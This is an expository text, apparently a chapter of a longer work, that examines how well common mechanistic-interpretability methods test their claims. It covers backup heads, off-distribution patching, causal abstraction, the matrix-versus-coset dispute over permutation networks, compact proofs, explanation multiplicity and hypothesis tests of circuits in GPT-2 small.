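### When other components take over

When researchers ablated the Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small, backup heads compensated, which hid the importance of the Name Mover Heads. McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a person plays.

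One experiment measured each layer's importance in two ways: how much its output adds directly to the score of the model's preferred answer, and how far that score falls when the output is replaced with one from a different prompt. For most layers and prompts, the second figure was smaller than the first. It should have been at least as large, because replacing the output should also disrupt any later layers that rely on it.

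Ablating one attention layer often made a later one contribute more to the answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these two responses made up for about 70% of the drop in the score. So if a layer adds 1 point to the score, ablating it might lower the score by only 0.3. Running more prompts would make the 0.3 estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 1.

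Wang and colleagues guessed that backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. DeepMind found backups in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

One remedy is to ablate the main components first and then look for others that have become more important. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests this on the eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small. When researchers ablate heads one at a time, a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When they ablate the Name Mover Heads first, this rises to 94%. But the method only works if researchers know which components to ablate first.

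Some apparent repair may not be a response to damage. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) attributes part of it to components that already work against the answer in the intact model. One of these, head 10.7, has less to suppress once the Name Mover Heads are gone. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that, as researchers removed ten heads one by one from a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, suppression fell almost to zero while the backup heads contributed more. The backup heads did not contribute more when researchers removed only the ablated heads' direct contribution to their inputs, so they must be responding to some wider effect of the ablation.

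### Activations that no input produces

An intervention can also put a network into a state that no input would produce. In the toy network, *h*₁ always equals *h*₂ and *h*₃ is always 0, so the patched activations (1, 3, 2) are such a state. A patch along one direction combines part of one activation with the rest of another, and there may be no input that produces the combination. Wu and colleagues say that patches of this kind stay within the normal range because they copy values from real inputs, but this is true of each value separately and not necessarily of the combination.

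*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) tested how common this is. It compared normal activations with those produced by patching along an average difference, passing activations through a sparse autoencoder, and DAS. All three moved the activations further from the normal ones than two normal samples were from each other, even where the intervention had the intended effect on behaviour.

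Ablation has the same problem, because it may replace a component's output with a value the component never produces, such as zero or an average. The choice of replacement value also affects researchers' scores for whole circuits. If an altered activation is unusual, the conclusion may still be true, but the experiment might show how the network reacts to something unfamiliar, when the claim is about how it handles ordinary text. Researchers can check for this by comparing the altered activations with a large sample of normal ones.

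### Can any network match any algorithm?

A single successful patch may seem too easy a test, so researchers sometimes require the network to match an entire algorithm, an approach based on the theory of causal abstraction. They write down an algorithm and choose a map from its intermediate steps to the network's activations. Then they change the value of a step in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether both give the same output. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these changes for which the outputs agree. A high score looks like strong evidence because one algorithm has to predict the results of many interventions.

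Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the score means nothing if the map can take any form. Their theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as finite texts can.
2. Different inputs give different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would lead to it.
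4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm that solves the task matches the network perfectly, as long as the changes use values that come from actual inputs. Roughly speaking, each input produces distinct activations, so an unrestricted map can identify the input from them and compute the algorithm's intermediate steps itself. After a change to one of those steps, the map can select activations that produce the output the algorithm requires. The match can therefore be perfect because the map computes the algorithm's steps, while the network may be doing something quite different.

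Sutter and colleagues also trained maps, because a perfect map could exist without anyone being able to find it. They used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and an algorithm for the name task with one intermediate step, which records the order of the names. A flexible, non-linear map reached 100% accuracy on new examples in models of every size with random weights, although none of these models could do the task. A linear map came close to 100% only once the largest model was fully trained, and its accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. The linear map therefore passed the null control of random weights, which the non-linear map failed.

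Training doesn't always find a map. On a task about whether pairs of inputs are equal, one algorithm copied the first input and then computed the answer. Accuracy for this algorithm stayed at about 50%, even with a non-linear map. Sutter and colleagues suspect their map was not powerful enough.

Restricting researchers to linear maps makes it possible to fail the test, but a network might store information in a form that no linear map can read well, as in the earlier example of two properties stored in one number. Linearity is also not enough, because patching along a direction is a linear method and it succeeded on a random MLP. Researchers can also limit the map's complexity, test it on new kinds of sentence and repeat the search on random networks. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) considers using an independent philosophical theory of what internal states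 represent to rule out some of the possible matches. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. But if researchers choose the permitted maps before the experiment and the same search fails on random networks, a high score is much harder to get by accident.

### Should papers state their assumptions?

Economists who claim that one thing causes another usually state the assumptions under which their data support that claim over its rivals, which they call identification. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that interpretability researchers should do the same, because they often report a good score as though it established the mechanism, without stating the assumptions this requires.

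| Method | Evidence that papers usually report | What they also have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The patch changes the score gap | The effect follows the network's normal path, and the circuit includes every path that matters |
| Steering with an SAE | Steering changes behaviour | The SAE's directions are the network's own and don't split into smaller ones |
| Causal abstraction | Interchange accuracy is high | The match comes from the network and not from the search for a map |
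| Probing with ablation | Ablation changes behaviour or fails to | The information was in the place researchers ablated, and they removed all of it |

Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers to see how often researchers state such assumptions. None had a section on them, though six discussed some. Five papers treated a score as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three did so in part. The two papers that separated the two, one of them by Makelov and colleagues, were mainly criticisms of existing methods. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and one person coded them, so the figures can't show how common the problem is in the field.

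In a second audit, two coders reviewed 30 papers and again found no section on identification assumptions. Either 19 or 26 of the papers used a score in place of an argument about identification, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements. The coders' agreement about whether papers disclosed their assumptions was low, at 0.26 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

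The second audit has a more basic weakness, which is that the coders had only titles, abstracts and details such as the venue and year. An abstract rarely mentions that a paper has a section on assumptions, so the coders would probably have found none even if many of the papers had one. By Mayo's weak requirement, finding no such sections in 30 papers is therefore poor evidence that they are missing. The first audit provides better evidence because it included searches of the main text, but it covered only about ten papers. Counting sections can also miss papers that test an assumption without listing it. Makelov and colleagues tested one with their random MLP.

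The proposed rule has five parts. Authors would:

1. say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim;
2. name the strategy that supports it;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons to believe them;
4. for each main assumption, test it, show how the conclusions depend on it, or say what finding would count against it;
5. explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

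Lin and Liu say that researchers who see interpretability as engineering can avoid the rule by not making causal claims. They answer the objection that formal requirements are premature by arguing that the interventions depend on these assumptions whether or not anyone writes them down. They acknowledge that the sections could become boilerplate and want reviewers to watch for this.

The rule would make it easier for readers to see what a claim depends on. But a paper could comply without running any new experiment, because the fourth part allows authors to state only what would count against an assumption. Other researchers would then know what to test, but the claim would be no better tested than before.

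### Interventions that a false claim would probably fail

Suppose researchers claim that GPT-2 small uses a certain direction to track which name came first. The best intervention for testing this claim depends on how it might be false.

| Possible mistake | Intervention | Likely result if researchers have made the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The patch opens an unused path | Patch the whole component, then only the readable part of the direction | Most of the effect disappears |
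| The search finds such a direction in any network | Repeat the search with random weights | It finds one that works as well |
| The direction fits only the training examples | Patch between sentences with new names and wording | The effect disappears |
| The direction carries the names and not their order | Patch between sentences with different names in the same order | The prediction changes when it shouldn't |

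If researchers claim instead that a component doesn't matter, they should ablate it together with its likely backups. A large drop in the score would count against the claim.

Makelov and colleagues' direction in the main list still worked well on new names and wording, and when they patched the whole list or only the readable part. They also calculated a second direction, without training it on the model's outputs, by working out which change to the list would most shift the Name Mover Heads' attention from one name to the other. The learned direction has a cosine similarity of 0.78 to this one, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. This similarity is not conclusive, because an illusory direction made of equal parts used and unused, as in the toy network, could reach 0.71.

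Patching along the calculated direction was a better test. If that direction, like *h*₃, could affect the output but didn't vary between ordinary sentences, the patch would have done nothing. Instead, the patch reduced the score gap by 111.5%. This is good evidence that the order of the names reaches the Name Mover Heads along roughly this direction, at least in sentences like those tested. It doesn't settle how earlier heads work out the order, because different accounts of that step could predict the same result. The same problem arises for small networks that multiply permutations.

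## What if two explanations fit the same evidence?

Two teams studied the same kind of network, which combines permutations, and came to different conclusions about how it works. They disagreed even though such a network should be easy to explain. It has one hidden layer, mathematicians understand the task completely, and researchers can run the network on every possible input.

A permutation rearranges a row of objects. Five objects have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 permutations, and doing two in a row always has the same effect as some single permutation. The network receives two permutations, *a* and *b*, and has to output the single permutation, written *ab*, that has the same effect as doing *b* and then *a*. There are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs.

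Each hidden neuron adds a number that depends on *a* to a number that depends on *b*. It then applies a ReLU, which keeps a positive sum and turns a negative one into zero. The output layer combines the neurons' activations into a score for each of the 120 possible answers.

### Matrices or cosets?

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the networks multiply matrices. If three objects sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each of their six permutations is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2 × 2 matrix can describe. Multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for the combined permutation. Mathematicians call such a set of matrices a representation. Five objects can sit at five points in four-dimensional space that are all the same distance apart, which gives a representation by 4 × 4 matrices. Another representation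 assigns each permutation a single number, 1 if it amounts to an even number of swaps and −1 if it amounts to an odd number.

If ρ(*a*) is the matrix for *a*, the matrix account has three steps:

1. The embeddings turn *a* and *b* into ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*).
2. The hidden layer multiplies them, which gives ρ(*ab*).
3. For each possible answer *c*, the output layer multiplies ρ(*ab*) by the inverse of ρ(*c*) and adds up the diagonal entries of the result. This sum, the trace, is the score of *c*.

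If *c* is the right answer, the matrices cancel and the trace has its largest possible value, which is 4 for the 4 × 4 matrices.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, copied this set-up and concluded that the networks track cosets. Take four objects and the six permutations that leave the fourth one where it is. Combining any two of the six gives another of the six, so they form what mathematicians call a subgroup. If each of them is followed by a swap of places 1 and 4, the result is the six permutations that move an object from place 4 to place 1. That set is a coset. With five objects, 24 permutations move an object from place 5 to place 1, and a neuron can check whether *ab* is one of them:

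1. *b* moves the object in place 5 to some place *j*.
2. *a* moves the object in some place *k* to place 1.
3. *ab* moves the object from place 5 to place 1 only if *j* and *k* are the same.

To compare the two places, the neuron assigns the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to places 1 to 5 and subtracts *j*'s number from *k*'s. The difference is zero if the places are the same. The ReLU keeps only positive differences, so the neuron misses half the cases where the places differ, but a second neuron that subtracts in the opposite order can cover those. If either neuron is active, *ab* can't be one of the 24 permutations, and the output layer can score the other 96 higher. Together, the 25 such checks, one for each starting place and destination, identify any permutation.

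### Would a coset network have given the same evidence?

Chughtai and colleagues had four pieces of evidence for the matrix account. The first was that the scores behaved like traces. In the network they studied most closely, the traces for the 4 × 4 and the even-or-odd representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. When they kept only this part of the scores, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) fell by 70%.

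But the trace for the 4 × 4 matrices equals the number of objects that *ab* and *c* send to the same place, minus one. If *c* is right, they match on all five objects and the trace is 4. If *c* differs from the right answer by one swap, they match on three and the trace is 2. A network that checks cosets also gives high scores to answers that send many objects to the right places, so its scores would resemble traces too. Stander and colleagues prove this connection more generally.

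The second piece of evidence was that the embeddings used only 17 of a possible 120 independent directions, 16 for the entries of the 4 × 4 matrices and one for the even-or-odd value. A coset network that records where each object goes would also need 17. Its 25 yes-or-no facts form a 5 × 5 table with exactly one "yes" in every row and column, so only 4 × 4 = 16 of them can vary independently. The seventeenth direction comes from the even permutations, which are also a subgroup.

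Third, Chughtai and colleagues found ρ(*ab*) in the hidden layer. They could recover the matrices from the activations almost exactly, and they measured how much of the variance in the neurons' activity came from ρ(*a*), ρ(*b*) and ρ(*ab*). The coset neuron described above would also contain ρ(*ab*), because its activation is always 0 when *ab* moves the object from place 5 to place 1 and averages 2 otherwise. The table compares their measurements with figures calculated for that neuron.

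| Source of the variance | Measured | Calculated for the coset neuron |
|---|---|---|
| ρ(*a*) | 39.6% | 38.8% |
| ρ(*b*) | 37.1% | 38.8% |
| ρ(*ab*) | 11.3% | 11.8% |
| Anything else | 12.1% | 10.6% |

The fourth piece of evidence came from ablation. Removing the part of the hidden activity that corresponds to the 4 × 4 matrix for *ab* raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Removing the parts that the matrix account treats as noise did no harm and often helped. In a coset network, however, the directions that correspond to the *ab* matrix carry the information about cosets, so removing them would be just as damaging.

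All four results would therefore have looked much the same if the coset account were true. They did test other claims severely. For example, a network that had simply memorised 14,400 answers would be very unlikely to use only 17 directions. But the results could not have shown that the network tracked cosets, and Chughtai and colleagues had no reason to look for a test that could, because nobody had yet proposed the coset account.

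### Interventions that a network without cosets also passes

Stander and colleagues tested their coset account on 128 networks trained on five objects. They changed parts of each network and checked whether its performance changed as they expected. The results agreed with their account. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value improved the networks, and they thought the matrix account could not explain this.

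Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) then ran a null control in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*. They trained 128 networks to add numbers modulo 53, as on a clock with 53 hours. Because 53 is prime, addition modulo 53 has only trivial subgroups, so these networks can't be using the coset method. Yet the networks responded to every intervention in the same way as the original ones.

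| Intervention | Five objects: accuracy | Five objects: loss | Modulo 53: accuracy | Modulo 53: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.55% | 0.0711 |
| Swap the embeddings of *a* and *b* | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | about 22.4 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.69% | 0.0663 |
| Replace the ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
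| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 0.029 | 49.80% | 1.79 |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.17% | 0.780 |

The result for the absolute value looks striking, since the loss falls by a factor of about five million. But any network will behave this way if its neurons are arranged so that a certain part of their activity cancels out. A ReLU can be written as

ReLU(*x*) = *x*/2 + |*x*|/2

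If the *x*/2 terms cancel when the output layer adds up the neurons, only the |*x*|/2 terms matter. Replacing the ReLU with |*x*| then doubles every score, and so doubles the right answer's lead. For a network that is almost always right, this roughly squares the loss. Squaring 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ gives about 4 × 10⁻¹², and the measured loss was a tenth of that. The cancellation also explains why reversing both signs has no effect, since |−*x*| equals |*x*|.

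Swapping the embeddings is an even weaker test. Order matters when combining permutations, so almost any method would fail if *a* and *b* were swapped. Opposite results from these interventions could have counted against the coset account, but the actual results were poor evidence for it.

Stander and colleagues had better evidence from the neurons. For each neuron, they looked for the subgroup whose cosets best described the numbers it received. In the vast majority of neurons, the variation left within cosets was less than a millionth of the total. The group of permutations of five objects has only 156 subgroups, so searching for the best one is very unlikely to have produced such a close fit by chance. The matrix account did not predict this fit. The fit was a severe test of the claim that neurons treat all members of a coset alike, but not of the claim that the network uses this to find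 the answer.

### The structure that both accounts missed

Wu and colleagues confirmed both groups' observations. Every network they examined had neurons that drew on a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had found, and that were nearly constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had found.

The triangle shows how both can be true. The matrix for a permutation transforms the whole plane and moves the three corners onto one another. In the networks for five objects, the 4 × 4 matrices do the same with five points. Each neuron's input from *a* is the position of one of these points along a fixed direction, after the matrix for *a* has moved it. The point can land in only five places, so the neuron can receive only five different numbers, such as the 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the example. Each number comes from a matrix and is the same for every permutation in a coset.

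Neither earlier account had explained how the neurons work together. Wu and colleagues found that all the neurons in a group use the same direction, every pair of points has a neuron, and each pair has the same total weight. The output weights come from the same points. If a network fits this description exactly, the score of an answer depends only on how that answer differs from the right one, so a network that gets one pair of permutations right must get all 14,400 pairs right.

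Wu and colleagues' account also explains a puzzling result from Chughtai and colleagues, who trained 50 networks that differed only in their random seeds. The networks learned one representation by 4 × 4 matrices much more often than another of the same size. According to Wu and colleagues, the more common one needs at least five points and therefore 25 neurons, while the other needs ten points and 100 neurons.

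He, Wang and colleagues (2026) later explained part of this structure mathematically in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*. They studied networks that square each neuron's input instead of applying a ReLU, and proved that training almost always leads each neuron to use a single representation (or a closely related pair), in the simplest possible form, with its input and output weights aligned. The coset account does not explain why neurons keep to one representation, since many subgroups would involve several. The theorem does not show that neurons must use a small set of points, so it supports Wu and colleagues' description of individual neurons better than their description of the whole network.

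### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Wu and colleagues wanted a test that would expose gaps in an explanation, including their own. They used compact proofs, a method introduced by Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. The idea is that someone who really understands a network should be able to guarantee its accuracy without running it on every input. For permutations, the proof works as follows:

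1. Build an idealised network that does exactly what the explanation describes.
2. Calculate the right answer's lead over every other answer in the idealised network.
3. Calculate how far the real network's scores could be from the idealised ones, assuming the worst.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than this possible error. The real network must get all of these right.

Suppose the right answer leads by 10 in the idealised network. If the error can't exceed 4, the right answer still leads by at least 6 in the real network. If the error could be as large as 12, the proof has to count the input as a failure, even if the real network gets it right. A bad explanation makes the idealised network differ a lot from the real one, but it can't produce a false guarantee because the calculation accounts for that difference. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a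 way to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity, since a good explanation should give a high bound from a short proof.

Gross and colleagues first tried this on small networks that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Trying all 17 million inputs takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and gives the true accuracy, 99.92% on average. They then used part of their explanation, including the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters, to prove an accuracy of at least 95% using about four million times fewer operations. Shorter proofs relied on more of the explanation and gave weaker bounds, typically 70% or less. The explanation was only approximately right, and each approximation added to the error the proof had to allow for.

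Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on five objects. Using their own explanation, they proved that 45 of the networks were at least 95% accurate. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. The coset account gave a lower bound of 0% on accuracy for every network. The matrix account didn't give a useful bound either, because it doesn't specify how the ReLUs multiply the matrices.

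Their explanation failed for many of the other networks, often for reasons they could identify. In some networks, neurons in the same group used different directions, and in others, some pairs of points had no neuron. When Wu and colleagues excluded the 45% of networks with one of these problems, the average guarantee rose from 50.4% to 91.7%, so the average for the excluded networks was close to zero. The networks with inconsistent directions also had higher losses and larger weights, perhaps because training had got stuck at a worse solution. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half the networks.

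A high bound from a short proof is strong evidence for the explanation behind the proof, because the proof succeeds only if the network's weights are close to the ones the explanation describes. If the explanation were badly wrong, the bound would very probably have been low. Someone may still find another way to describe the same weights, since no test can rule out explanations that nobody has thought of.

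A low bound is much weaker evidence against an explanation. Small errors in different parts of a network may largely cancel out, but a proof must allow for the case where they all add up unless that case can be ruled out. In one of Gross and colleagues' proofs, this made the worst-case error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. The problem is likely to be worse in networks with many layers, so even a correct explanation of a large language model might not guarantee anything.

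### Refuted, incomplete or unproven?

Wu and colleagues did not refute the two earlier accounts. The table separates three verdicts that are easy to confuse.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | A result conflicts with the claim | All networks trained on this task learn the same representations |
| Incomplete | The claim is true but leaves out something it was supposed to explain | The neurons are nearly constant on cosets |
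| Unproven | Nobody has run a test that the claim would probably have failed if it were false | Networks with missing pairs of points approximate the full sum in another way |

Chughtai and colleagues themselves refuted the claim in the first row when they found that their 50 networks had learned different representations. Wu and colleagues present the claim in the last row as a guess.

Whether the evidence supports an explanation can depend on how the explanation is worded. Stander and colleagues wrote that they had "completely" reverse engineered the network. That claim is false, because they hadn't found how the neurons fit together, but their description of the individual neurons is correct. Similarly, the evidence supports the claim that the network multiplies matrices if this means only that the hidden layer contains ρ(*ab*), but there is no good evidence that the network multiplies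 and adds the entries of the two matrices as a person would.

Researchers should stop relying on a refuted claim, but they can build on an incomplete one, as Wu and colleagues did when they combined the observations about representations and cosets. An unproven claim needs a better test. The coset account is unproven rather than refuted, because its bound of 0% shows only that this proof failed. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stricter than necessary.

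Both of the original papers had passed peer review. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses the dispute to argue for continuous review on a public platform, where researchers could post replications, negative results and criticisms, and trace which claims depend on which evidence. Most of the evidence fitted both accounts, which was a bigger problem than inconsistent methods, the paper's explanation for the conflict. Inconsistent methods explain little here because the second team had deliberately copied the first team's set-up. A platform would help if it encouraged people to post controls like the one with 53 numbers, which tested an existing claim without proposing a new one.

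### Thousands of explanations for one small network

If two careful teams could disagree about such a simple network, many more explanations may also have been able to pass their tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) asks whether the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability allow only one explanation, and counts the explanations that pass in networks small enough to make counting possible.

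One of the networks computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Researchers can explain such a network in two ways. One is to find a circuit that gives the right answers on its own, then work out what its neurons do. This approach produced 85 perfect circuits with 45,543 valid interpretations, an average of more than 500 per circuit. The other is to start with an algorithm and look for a part of the network that matches it. The researchers tried only two algorithms, but both matched perfectly, and 159 parts of the network matched one or the other.

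The exact numbers shouldn't be taken too seriously. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a circuit has to get only four answers right, and the total also depends on how different two interpretations must be to count as separate. But the number of valid explanations grew with the size of the network, and the permutation networks show that even 14,400 inputs may not be enough to single out one explanation.

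An invented network shows how this can happen. It has two inputs, *x* and *y*, which are 0 or 1, and four neurons:

output = ½[ReLU(*x* + *y*) − 2 ReLU(*x* + *y* − 1)] + ½[ReLU(*x* − *y*) + ReLU(*y* − *x*)]

Each bracket is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. If any output above ¼ counts as "true", the two neurons that use the sum of the inputs can do the task alone, and so can the two that use the difference. One researcher might report that the network adds its inputs and corrects for the case where both are 1, and another that it compares them. Their circuits would both have perfect accuracy but share no neurons.

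In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) found a similar problem when studying how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John. Mahale ran the search for circuits with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. Half of the pairs of circuits shared no more than about 4% of their connections. The most common conclusion, from 41% of the successful searches, was that the behaviour depends on a large circuit mainly in the early layers. The next most common, from 28%, was that it depends on a small circuit mainly in the late layers.

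Part of this disagreement comes from comparing large circuits with small ones. Among circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs disagreed about whether the early, middle or late layers were most important, compared with 38% for random circuits. So the searches found something real, but a reader who sees only one search can't tell how much its result depends on the settings. The sample is also uneven, because one measure of success accounted for 52% of the circuits.

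### Does an explanation have to be unique?

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, searches using different inputs for the same task found different circuits that were interchangeable in function. If that is generally true, it matters less which circuit a search finds. But Mahale tested this in GPT-2 small and found that the circuits' functional agreement was barely above chance, at 0.015 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Both results could be right, since the studies used different models, and the first varied the inputs while Mahale varied the settings of the analysis.

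Another reply is that several explanations can be true at different levels. An engineer can describe a computer's circuits while a programmer describes its software, and both can be right. The permutation dispute ended roughly this way, with matrices and cosets as two descriptions of the same numbers. However, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* counts explanations as incompatible only if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but describe different computations. Such explanations are at the same level, so defending them all would require showing how each translates into the others, as Wu and colleagues did for matrices and cosets.

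For some purposes, a pragmatist would be right to say that an explanation needn't be unique as long as it lets people predict and control the network. Anyone who only wants to predict the invented network's answers can use either the sum or the difference, because both are always correct. But someone who wanted to stop it from computing XOR, and knew only about the two neurons that use the sum, would remove them and find that the network still gave the right answer every time.

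In that example, a better explanation is that the network does both calculations and averages them. Researchers could test this by removing each pair of neurons separately and then both together. Some surplus explanations therefore exist only because the usual standards accept a circuit that can do the task alone, regardless of what the rest of the network does. Each pair would get a perfect score by that standard, so researchers could not tell from the score that the other pair was there.

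## How well do statistical tests of circuits probe them?

Because a poor account of a circuit can still get a perfect score for faithfulness, researchers have looked for tests that such an account would be less likely to pass. They have tried many of these tests on the 26 attention heads that, according to Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 small uses to complete the sentence about Mary and John. Researchers call these heads the indirect-object circuit because Mary is the indirect object of "gave".

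### The original tests

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads that directly affect the score of "Mary", then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. They tested some parts of their account more severely than others.

One of the better tests checked whether the heads that notice that "John" has appeared before pass on the name itself or only its position in the sentence. The researchers replaced the heads' output with output from sentences where the position signal was different. This reduced the score gap by at least 88% as much as patching the later heads that use the signal. When they changed the name and kept the position, the effect was less than 8% as large. If these heads mainly passed on the name, the results would very probably have been reversed.

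Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model works by discarding repeated names, it should struggle when both names are repeated. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the drink, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so adding a sentence wasn't enough to cause the mistake. But a model that favours the name it has seen less often would also behave like this. And if the model only discarded repeated names, it would have no basis for choosing between them, yet it still preferred the right one 77% of the time. They acknowledge that they don't fully understand these cases.

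The tests of the circuit as a whole were weaker. Its score gap was 0.46 smaller than the model's, a faithfulness of 87%. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that lower the right name's score, came within 0.1 of the model's gap, so faithfulness gave no reason to prefer the fuller circuit. Removing random sets of heads showed that the simpler circuit was less complete, but when an automated search chose the heads to remove, both circuits did about equally badly.

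Wang and colleagues also checked that the circuit had no unnecessary heads. For each head, they looked for a set of other heads such that, with that set removed, removing this head as well would change the score gap. Every head passed, but some changed the gap by only about 1%. Because they could choose a favourable set for each head, an unnecessary head had several chances to look useful. They also didn't measure how often heads outside the circuit would reach 1%.

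### Six circuits and three strict tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, wanted tests with a clearer standard of comparison. They described each circuit as a set of edges, which are the connections between heads, MLPs, the input and the output. Two of their six circuits were hard-coded, meaning that a compiler had turned a short program into a network's weights. The other four came from trained networks:

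- the indirect-object circuit;
- a greater-than circuit, which GPT-2 small uses to complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73;
- an induction circuit, which repeats whatever followed the same text earlier, so that a second "Durs" leads to "ley" if "Dursley" has already appeared;
- a docstring circuit, which predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.

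Their three strictest tests were:

1. **Equivalence.** If the circuit is as good as the model, each should outscore the other about equally often. The circuit passes unless the data show that it wins on less than 40% or more than 60% of inputs.
2. **Independence.** If the circuit contains everything relevant to the task, the rest of the network should know nothing about it. The circuit passes unless the data show that the scores of what is left are related to the full model's scores.
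3. **Minimality.** Every edge should matter. The researchers add random paths to the circuit and measure the effect of removing an added edge. The circuit passes unless the data show that one of its own edges matters more than an added one less than 90% of the time.

| Circuit | Equivalence (share of wins) | Independence (p-value) | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hard-coded circuits | Pass (always tie) | Pass (1.000) | Pass |
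| Induction | Fail (3%) | Pass (0.669) | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail (24%) | Fail (0.01) | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail (7%) | Fail (below 0.001) | Fail |
| Docstring | Fail (10%) | Fail (0.01) | Unclear |

The hard-coded circuits are positive controls only for independence and minimality. They always tie with their networks, so Shi and colleagues couldn't run the equivalence test on them and counted them as passing by design. They report in the main results that the docstring circuit passes minimality, but in an appendix they report that it failed and that fewer than half of its edges stood out from the added ones.

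Shi and colleagues then removed edges, starting with those that mattered least. They could remove about 20% of the indirect-object circuit's edges and about 50% of the greater-than circuit's with little loss of faithfulness. This is consistent with the earlier finding that every head in the indirect-object circuit matters, because a head may need only some of its connections.

### Passing for lack of evidence

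A significance test rejects its null hypothesis only if the data would be improbable were that hypothesis true. In all three strict tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit, or the edge, is good. When the sample is small, almost no result is improbable enough to reject this hypothesis, so a bad circuit is more likely to pass.

Suppose a circuit truly beats the model on 65% of inputs, which is outside the permitted range. The table shows how often the equivalence test would detect this at the 5% significance level.

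| Inputs | The circuit fails if it wins on | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 or more, or 3 or fewer | 4% |
| 100 | 69 or more, or 31 or fewer | 23% |
| 1,000 | 626 or more, or 374 or fewer | 95% |

If a reader knows only that the circuit passed, the claim that it wins on less than 65% of inputs has a severity of 0.04 with 20 inputs and 0.95 with 1,000. Even the indirect-object circuit, which won 24% of the time, would probably have passed with 20 inputs, because five wins out of 20 aren't few enough to fail.

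Passing one of these tests is strong evidence for a circuit only if the test had enough data to expose a bad one. Shi and colleagues describe a pass as strong evidence, but they acknowledge that they didn't study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real fault. This matters most for the induction circuit, the only one from a trained network to pass the independence test. To three decimal places, its measured dependence was 0.001, the same as for the indirect-object and docstring circuits, which both failed. The induction circuit may have passed partly because its data, 40 stretches of text, made real dependence harder to distinguish from chance. The failures are more informative, because the design favoured the circuits.

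One remedy is to reverse the null hypothesis, so that a circuit passes only if the data rule out win rates below 40% and above 60%. No circuit could pass this test with 20 inputs. With 1,000, a circuit that truly wins half the time would pass practically every time, and one that truly wins 65% of the time would almost never pass.

The equivalence test counts wins regardless of their size, so a circuit whose scores were far too high on half the inputs and far too low on the rest would pass, however many inputs were used. The minimality test corrects for the number of edges tested by requiring stronger evidence against each one, so superfluous edges are harder to detect in a circuit that has many of them. Shi and colleagues compared each edge with at least 1,000 added ones, which should have limited this problem.

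### Is it better than a random circuit?

Shi and colleagues also compared each circuit with 100 random ones. Here the null hypothesis is that the circuit is more faithful than at most 90% of random circuits, so passing requires evidence that it does better, and the circuit must beat at least 96 of the 100. With fewer than 29 random circuits, even a circuit that beat them all would fail, so researchers can't help their circuit pass by collecting less data.

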